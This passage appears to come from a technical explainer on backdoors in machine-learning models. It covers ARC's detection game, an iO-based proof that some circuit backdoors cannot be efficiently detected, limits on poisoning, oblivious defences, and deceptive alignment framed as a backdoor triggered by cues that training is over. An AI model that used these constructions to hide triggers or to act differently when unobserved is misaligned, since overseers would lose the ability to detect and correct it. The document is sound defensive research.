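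Unlimited time does not help an inspector detect the backdoor, because honest networks of this type also contain such colliding inputs. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody can find these inputs efficiently, so the malicious trainer's only advantage is knowing some of them. This advantage grows exponentially with the compression n/m. An honest trainer could use the same vector as a watermark, since anyone can check that it works with two queries and only the trainer could have supplied it.

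### Judging one input at a time

The inspectors in these theorems must judge a model as a whole. A monitor running alongside a deployed model has an easier task, because it sees the input that the attacker actually uses. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), partly because, as ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains, a backdoored model resembles an AI system that behaves well only during training. They define a game for a given class of yes/no functions, such as decision trees or circuits of a certain size:

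1. The attacker chooses an original function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from this distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

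The defender has white-box access to the function and can draw further random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's strategy.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Otherwise, for the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 in a random place, and an input on which it almost certainly outputs 0. Even a defender with unlimited computing power could only guess which function it was, because the attacker has removed an unusual output at x* instead of adding one there.

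For a defender with unlimited time, the outcome depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't label the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no.

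Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best achievable probability of winning is the larger of one half and 1 − Θ(VC × ε), where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Reliable defence is therefore possible if and only if ε is small compared with 1/VC. With a VC dimension of one million, an attacker who may change the model's output on one input in a thousand can leave the defender no better than guessing, while an attacker limited to one input in a billion will almost always lose.

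In the winning strategy, the defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and learns a function from these examples alone. The defender then uses the learned function to predict the answer on the input in question. With that many examples, the chance that any of them falls on an altered input is at most one in five, and an optimal learner errs with probability at most about 5 × VC × ε. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and reports a backdoor if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer.

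If ε is too large, no defensive strategy works. The attacker can spread the distribution evenly over a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, choose f's labels on it at random, and flip the label of x*. The result is still a random labelling, so the defender can't distinguish the flipped label from the others.

The optimal learner takes exponential time. But if a class has an efficient learning algorithm, which finds an approximately correct function from random examples with high probability, the defender can use that instead. Efficient learnability therefore implies efficient defence, provided that ε is below some inverse polynomial. Efficient defence does not imply efficient learnability, and the counterexample is an artificial class of random functions. No efficient learner can predict these functions, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the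 attacker cannot find an f* close enough to f.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree on the given input and flag the input if the leaf is unusually deep.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε is 2^-60, and x* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and at depth b in f*. The two trees also disagree on every input that matches x* on the bits along both paths, and such inputs make up at least 2^-(a+b) of all inputs. So a + b must be at least 60, and one of the two leaves must be at depth 30 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in f with probability at most 1,000 × 2^-30, which is less than one in a million. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in f*, and the check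 takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

Defences of this kind, which examine how a function computes its answer, are harder to find for other classes. For Boolean formulas, a defender could look for gates that receive an unlikely combination of values. Thomas Read found a counterexample, a formula that differs from "x_n AND x_(n−1)" on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in it receives every combination of values with probability at least 1/8, so no gate receives an unlikely combination on the trigger input. A defender would have to rewrite the formula before this check could detect the trigger.

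### Why general circuits have no efficient defence

For circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists if iO and one-way functions exist. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function R, whose owner can turn its key K into a punctured key for any chosen input x*. The punctured key gives the right output on every other input, but R's output on x* looks random to someone who has only the punctured key. Cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function. In the usual design, the outputs are the leaves of a binary tree in which each node's value generates the values of its two children. The punctured key lists the values of the nodes that branch off the path from the root to x*'s leaf, and these values generate every other leaf.

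Here R outputs a single bit and all n-bit inputs are equally likely. The proof compares three circuits, each obfuscated with iO:

- f computes R with the full key K. This is the original function.
- h uses the punctured key on every input except x*, for which it has the correct bit R_K(x*) stored separately.
- f* is built like h, but the stored bit is the wrong one. This is the backdoored function.

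The defender must distinguish f with a random input from f* with x*. The proof changes the first pair into the second in three steps, and an efficient defender cannot detect any of them.

The first step replaces the random input with x*. This changes nothing, because x* is also random and the attacker chose f before seeing it.

The second step replaces f with h. The two circuits compute the same function, and the attacker can pad them to the same size before obfuscating them. iO therefore guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell the obfuscated versions apart, even knowing x*.

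The third step replaces h with f*, which computes a different function, so iO alone no longer helps. But the two circuits differ only in the stored bit. Suppose a defender could tell them apart. Someone with the punctured key and a bit that is either R_K(x*) or random could then store that bit in a circuit of this form, obfuscate the circuit and show it to the defender. The defender's verdict would help them tell R_K(x*) from a random bit, which the punctured key is supposed to prevent. (This step needs an obfuscator that runs efficiently.)

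The defender therefore wins with a probability only negligibly above one half, even though they have the complete circuit and the trigger. But a defender with unlimited computing time would almost always win, because the backdoor changes one input in 2^n and the VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial in n.

The theorem rules out a defence that works for every circuit, and its proof uses an attacker who starts from an obfuscated pseudorandom function. A network trained for an ordinary task may be much easier to defend. The attack also fails against anyone who knows the full key K, since they can compute R_K(x*) and see that the circuit's output is wrong.

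Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input length. If a standard problem related to the RSA cryptosystem is hard, no algorithm can efficiently learn these circuits, so a defence could not rely on learning them. The answer matters for neural networks because a defence would also cover threshold circuits with a constant number of layers, which can be rewritten as circuits of logarithmic depth.

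### Backdoors planted through data

The attacker in ARC's game can write any function in the class, but many real attackers can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such attackers cannot hide the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training on labelled examples installs the rule in a model, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn the rule. Training therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct any rule it does install by running the same procedure.

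Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form with different secret keys. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. When recovering the key meant solving a hard lattice problem, both stayed at chance.

This is compatible with the earlier theorems, whose attackers tamper with the random numbers or write the function directly. The defender also still has to collect representative triggers, and someone who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor will usually have none.

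### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues suggested running the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averaging the answers. This cancels small changes that a key holder makes to the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan to make larger ones, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who wants a wrong answer on one particular input can also corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs, so that the average is still wrong.

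*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that does not rely on the neighbourhood of an input. It compares the approach to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results. Each call is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone learning which inputs were bad.

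For models, the defender wants answers that are accurate on average and essentially independent of anything the attacker did. The suspect model must be accurate, which the defender can check on a few random samples. The true relation between inputs and labels must also belong to a known, well-behaved family. Goldwasser and colleagues give methods for three such families. The methods need only black-box access to the model and assume uniformly distributed inputs.

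If the true relation is close to linear, the defender can estimate the correct output for an input x* by choosing two random points on a line with x*, querying the model at both and extrapolating. Each point, taken alone, must be uniformly distributed, so an attacker can't have corrupted many such points without spoiling the model's overall accuracy. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables n, and the method needs no labelled data, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. However, the suspect model must be much more accurate on most inputs than the result the defender wants. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the basic method requires the model's error on most inputs to be at most δ/(20n), which is 20,000 times smaller than δ when there are 1,000 variables.

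The same method works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on the line, but the loss of precision grows roughly as (nd²)^d.

The third family consists of functions on bit strings that combine a limited number of parities, each with a substantial weight. A parity records whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. An accurate model has to reflect all of these parities, whatever its author intended, so the defender can use the model to find them and then build a new model by estimating their weights from fresh data. The method works only if the suspect model errs on at most about one input in n², up to a constant factor. The family includes decision trees whose depth is logarithmic in n. For these trees, the method runs in polynomial time, while the best known algorithm for learning from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps.

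These results are consistent with ARC's theorem about circuits because the two settings restrict the attacker differently. In ARC's game, the attacker chooses the original function, the trigger is chosen at random, and the defender in effect has to recover the original function's exact answer. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the task, and they accept any answer from a clean, accurate model. They also prove that no such method can work for every distribution of data. Nobody has shown that human labels for photographs or text fit any of the three families. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

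## What the obfuscation results do and do not imply for interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to learn what it computes and how. The 2001 theorem shows that no obfuscator can hide certain secrets from a person who has the code. It does not settle whether interpretability can succeed, because it shows neither that nobody can understand code nor that having the code always helps. The proof uses programs designed so that anyone with their code can extract the secret, whereas the code of a well-made password check is hardly more useful to an attacker than a login screen.

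A program that no obfuscator can protect may still be very hard to read. Barak and colleagues remarked that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and that programmers have to work hard to keep their code out of that state.

### A Rice's theorem for circuits

Having a program's code does not always let someone find out what the program does. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that, for programs that may run forever, no algorithm can decide from the code any property of the function a program computes, except for properties that every program has or none has.

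The analogue of Rice's theorem for circuits and efficient algorithms is false, because anyone can check whether a circuit outputs 0 on the all-zeros input by running it once. But that check takes only one query, so having the code doesn't help. Barak and colleagues therefore conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a property of a circuit's function from the code, another efficient algorithm can decide it from queries and the circuit's size. They called this a "scaled-down Rice's theorem", and later authors call it the Black-Box Hypothesis. It covers only properties that depend on the function alone, which excludes properties such as containing twelve AND gates.

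If a VBB obfuscator existed, this conjecture would be true. An algorithm that decides such a property gives the same answer for a circuit and its obfuscated version, because both compute the same function. VBB security would then provide a simulator that reaches the same answer using only queries. The 2001 theorem rules out this proof but does not refute the conjecture.

Assuming that one-way functions exist, Barak and colleagues did refute a restricted version, in which the algorithm has to be right only on circuits from a specified set. They chose the circuits that compute some function in the unobfuscatable family, and took one bit of the hidden secret as the property. Anyone with the code can recover the original source and read off the bit, while someone who can only query the circuit has to guess. This argument doesn't refute the unrestricted version, because there the algorithm would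 also have to handle circuits outside the family. It could still extract a candidate for the source, but it would then have to check that the candidate and the given circuit agree on every input, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general.

Proving the unrestricted version of the hypothesis would resolve a famous open problem by showing that P and NP differ. Circuit-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on at least one input, takes about 2^n queries for n-bit inputs. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could solve it from the circuit's code, and the hypothesis would be false.

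Disproving it looks hard too. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, considered properties that are easy to decide from code but very sensitive. For some function f with a fairly small circuit, changing f's output on any one of exponentially many inputs changes whether f has the property. Such a property would give a fast way to solve Circuit-SAT for a circuit C:

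1. Convert C, by a standard randomised method, into a circuit that outputs 1 on exactly one input if C ever outputs 1, and on no input otherwise.
2. Move that input, if there is one, to a random position.
3. Combine the result with f's circuit, so that f's output flips at that position.
4. Decide the property for f and for the combined circuit. If the answers differ, C outputs 1 somewhere.

When f is sensitive on only a small fraction of inputs, a single attempt rarely succeeds, but a known amplification technique compensates. This would give a family of circuits of size 2^o(n) that solve Circuit-SAT in far fewer steps than trying all 2^n inputs. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false only if Circuit-SAT is easy, but they prove this only for counterexamples with this kind of structure.

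Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, proved the hypothesis for much weaker analysts. One class consists of circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a constant number of layers, and another of two-layer circuits that also have majority gates. Given the code of an arbitrary circuit, these analysts can decide only properties that every circuit has or none has. The proof starts with a function g that the analysts can't compute. For each y, it is easy to write a circuit that computes g(y) and, depending on the result, behaves like one of two fixed circuits, only one of which has the property. An analyst that could decide the property could therefore compute g(y), which is a contradiction. In 2021, Chapman and Williams called it a major open problem whether the hypothesis holds for analysts that can run any efficient algorithm.

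Even a proof of the full hypothesis would rule out only methods that work on every circuit. An interpretability researcher usually studies one network with a known training history and can give up on hard cases. The hypothesis also does not cover the many interpretability questions about how a network reaches its answers, which may differ between two networks that compute the same function.

### The argument from indistinguishability obfuscation

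A more serious case against interpretability starts from iO. In online discussions of AI safety, people have suggested that iO would probably be enough to defeat interpretability. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some programs are unintelligible even to a reader who has all their code.
2. Neural networks can contain such programs.
3. Ordinary training, a malicious developer or a capable AI system would put them there.
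4. The facts they hide include facts that matter for safety.

Cryptography supports the claim that unintelligible programs exist, but in a limited sense. Christiano and colleagues showed that if iO and one-way functions exist, a circuit can contain a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even when given the trigger. The result covers only one well-chosen fact about the program.

Neural networks can represent obfuscated programs. An artificial neuron that adds two binary inputs and fires if the sum exceeds 1.5 computes AND, and other weights give OR and NOT, so a deep enough network can copy any circuit gate by gate. But the overhead of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would make the network far too large to run.

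The claim that ordinary training would produce obfuscated networks is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody has shown that adjusting weights to reduce errors has an effect similar to iO. Kaneko's theorem also implies that training on labelled examples can't install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn. ARC considers it "rather unlikely" that training would produce anything as precise as the construction in its theorem, but finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, because most networks remain largely opaque to researchers.

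That reply has some merit, but the argument then no longer rests on cryptography. If a network is hard to interpret only because it is large and messy, no proof shows that interpreting it is as hard as solving a hard mathematical problem, and better tools may succeed where current ones fail.

A malicious developer can write weights directly instead of relying on training, and the 2022 backdoor in random Fourier features shows that in a narrow class of models they can hide a backdoor without indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). A capable AI system that could edit another model's weights would have the same options and face the same constraints.

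Whether the hidden facts matter for safety depends on what they are. Suppose two networks give the same output on every possible input, but one of them computes its outputs by plotting against its users. iO could make the two indistinguishable, but the plot would never affect an output, so the difference would matter only if someone later modified the network. iO also doesn't hide what a program does on a given input, since anyone who has the program can run it. Nappa (2026) similarly argues in *Endogenous Interpretation* that obfuscating ordinary software can destroy names, data types and traces of the programmer's intent, but has to keep whatever produces the observable behaviour, or the program would stop working.

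A program can hide the existence of a harmful input among its 2^n possible inputs. In ARC's theorem, the defender fails even when given that input, because they see the output but don't know what it should have been. This is a realistic problem for a loan-approval model, where a corrupt approval looks like any other. It is less of a problem when the output is plainly harmful, such as a command to delete a company's records, because a monitor can block that output without understanding the network.

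Another objection is that a worst-case theorem reveals little about typical networks. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* concedes that a contrived pair of indistinguishable mechanisms may interest only theorists. Such a pair would leave open how to measure failures in practice and whether a method that sometimes fails can fail gracefully. But an adversary can choose the worst case deliberately, so the argument from iO is much stronger for a network from an untrusted supplier than for one that its user trained.

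### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

Even a developer who trusts their own staff might end up with a deceptively aligned model, one that works out what its training rewards and performs well unless it detects clues that it is no longer in training. ARC compares this to a backdoor. The well-behaved model the developer intended corresponds to the original function, the deceptive model to the backdoored function, and the clue that sets off bad behaviour to the trigger. The analogy treats the training process as the attacker, since no person plants the backdoor.

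ARC acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect because its game uses a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model would recognise its trigger by reasoning about its situation. ARC used random triggers because this reasoning is hard to formalise and an attacker with no restrictions always wins. Any particular restriction, though, may be unrealistic.

The difference matters for the defence that learns new models from the suspect one and takes their majority vote, which works if the suspect model's deviations are rare compared with 1/VC, where VC is the VC dimension. This defence looks promising in theory because a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to that number, a model that deviated more often than that would do so repeatedly during training, and training would correct it, leaving only deviations rare enough for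 the defence to catch.

But the defence works by avoiding a randomly placed trigger, and a model trained from scratch could become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. ARC also worries that methods for making a model more "normal" could favour deceptive models, because strategic reasoning may be a deeper and more general way of doing well than a collection of narrow habits.

The analogy is more encouraging when applied to the theorem that general circuits have no efficient defence. A defender who knew the attacker's secret key would win easily. A developer has no such key but can observe the whole training process. ARC suggests that this information might make detection feasible when the weights alone are not enough, and proposes a variant of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computations. Nobody has shown that a training record would be sufficient. If it were, a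 developer could run checks that are impossible for a customer who has only the finished weights.

### Explanations that exist but may be impossible to find

ARC's research also depends on a more basic belief, that a network's behaviour has an explanation in its structure. A trained network makes far fewer errors on its training data than a random one would, and ARC does not think this can be mere coincidence. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had informally proposed a similar principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in 2025, turns this principle into a conjecture about circuits.

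The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. Such a circuit turns each string of 3n bits into a different string of the same length. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random rearrangement of all strings each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of an output that does too. One would expect about a thousand such cases. The probability of finding none is

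(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n),

which for n = 10 is about 10^-445. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking algorithm V that reads a circuit C and a piece of advice π, such that:

- for every C with the property, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
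- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice resembles a proof but can be weaker, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The conjecture requires only that the advice exists, not that there is a method for finding it. Obfuscation shows how hard finding it could be. Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit that has the property. The advice could consist of the original circuit, the obfuscator's coin tosses and an explanation of the original. V could rerun the obfuscator, confirm that the result matches, and check the explanation. Someone with only the obfuscated circuit might never find this advice. The conjecture and iO are therefore compatible, and proving the conjecture would not refute the pessimistic argument.

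People might not understand the advice either. ARC doesn't require explanations to be readable, because it wants to use them in automatic safety checks, such as estimating the risk of rare failures. If the conjecture is false for a substantive reason, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable even in this sense.

A forum version of the post, *a computational no coincidence principle*, adds that ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for a while. ARC has since turned to a more concrete goal, described in its *Competing with sampling*, of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. Success would be especially valuable for rare triggers, which random inputs almost never hit.

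### Reading real networks

Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, tested interpretability tools on a scrambled version of GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. They renumbered every token (a word or piece of a word) using one fixed, secret permutation, and trained the model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They then compared it with the standard GPT-2-small on eight prompts. In a typical prompt, John and Mary go to the shops, John gives the bag to somebody, and the model has to supply "Mary".

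To locate the computation, they copied internal values from a run on the correct prompt into a run on an altered one and checked whether the right answer came back. In the standard model, the decisive information moved to the end of the sentence between layers 6 and 8, and later layers hardly changed it. In the scrambled model, the same route was visible but more diffuse, and layers 9 to 11 continued to alter the result. Their findings about attention heads, the components that move information between words, partly conflict. In one analysis, the same heads dominated in both models, but in another, the two most helpful heads in the standard model had no consistent effect in the scrambled one.

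These differences are weak evidence about obfuscation. A model trained from scratch starts with random values for every token, so renumbering the tokens only changes where each token's values are stored in a table. Different training data and a different random start could easily explain the rest. Florencio and Barton also discuss linear transformations of a model's internal values, but they describe only the token permutation in their method.

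The scheme also falls far short of cryptographic obfuscation. Apart from the token table, the network's structure remains visible, and there is no proof that undoing the permutation requires solving a hard problem. Florencio and Barton cite an attack that recovers nearly all prompts from shuffled internal values in related schemes. Their experiment therefore can't show how interpretability tools would perform against iO.

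Neural networks are hard to interpret even when no one has deliberately obfuscated them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey attributes the change mainly to the needs of present-day safety work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

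Neither change is evidence that training produces cryptographic obfuscation, since size and complexity could account for the difficulty. Partial tools are also already useful. Anthropic's researchers can translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and the company runs monitors based on such tools in production. They also use interpretability to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

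Lindsey considers this work more urgent because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss more. Monitors that inspect internal activity can work on one input at a time, as the defender does in ARC's game, and don't need a full explanation of the network. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
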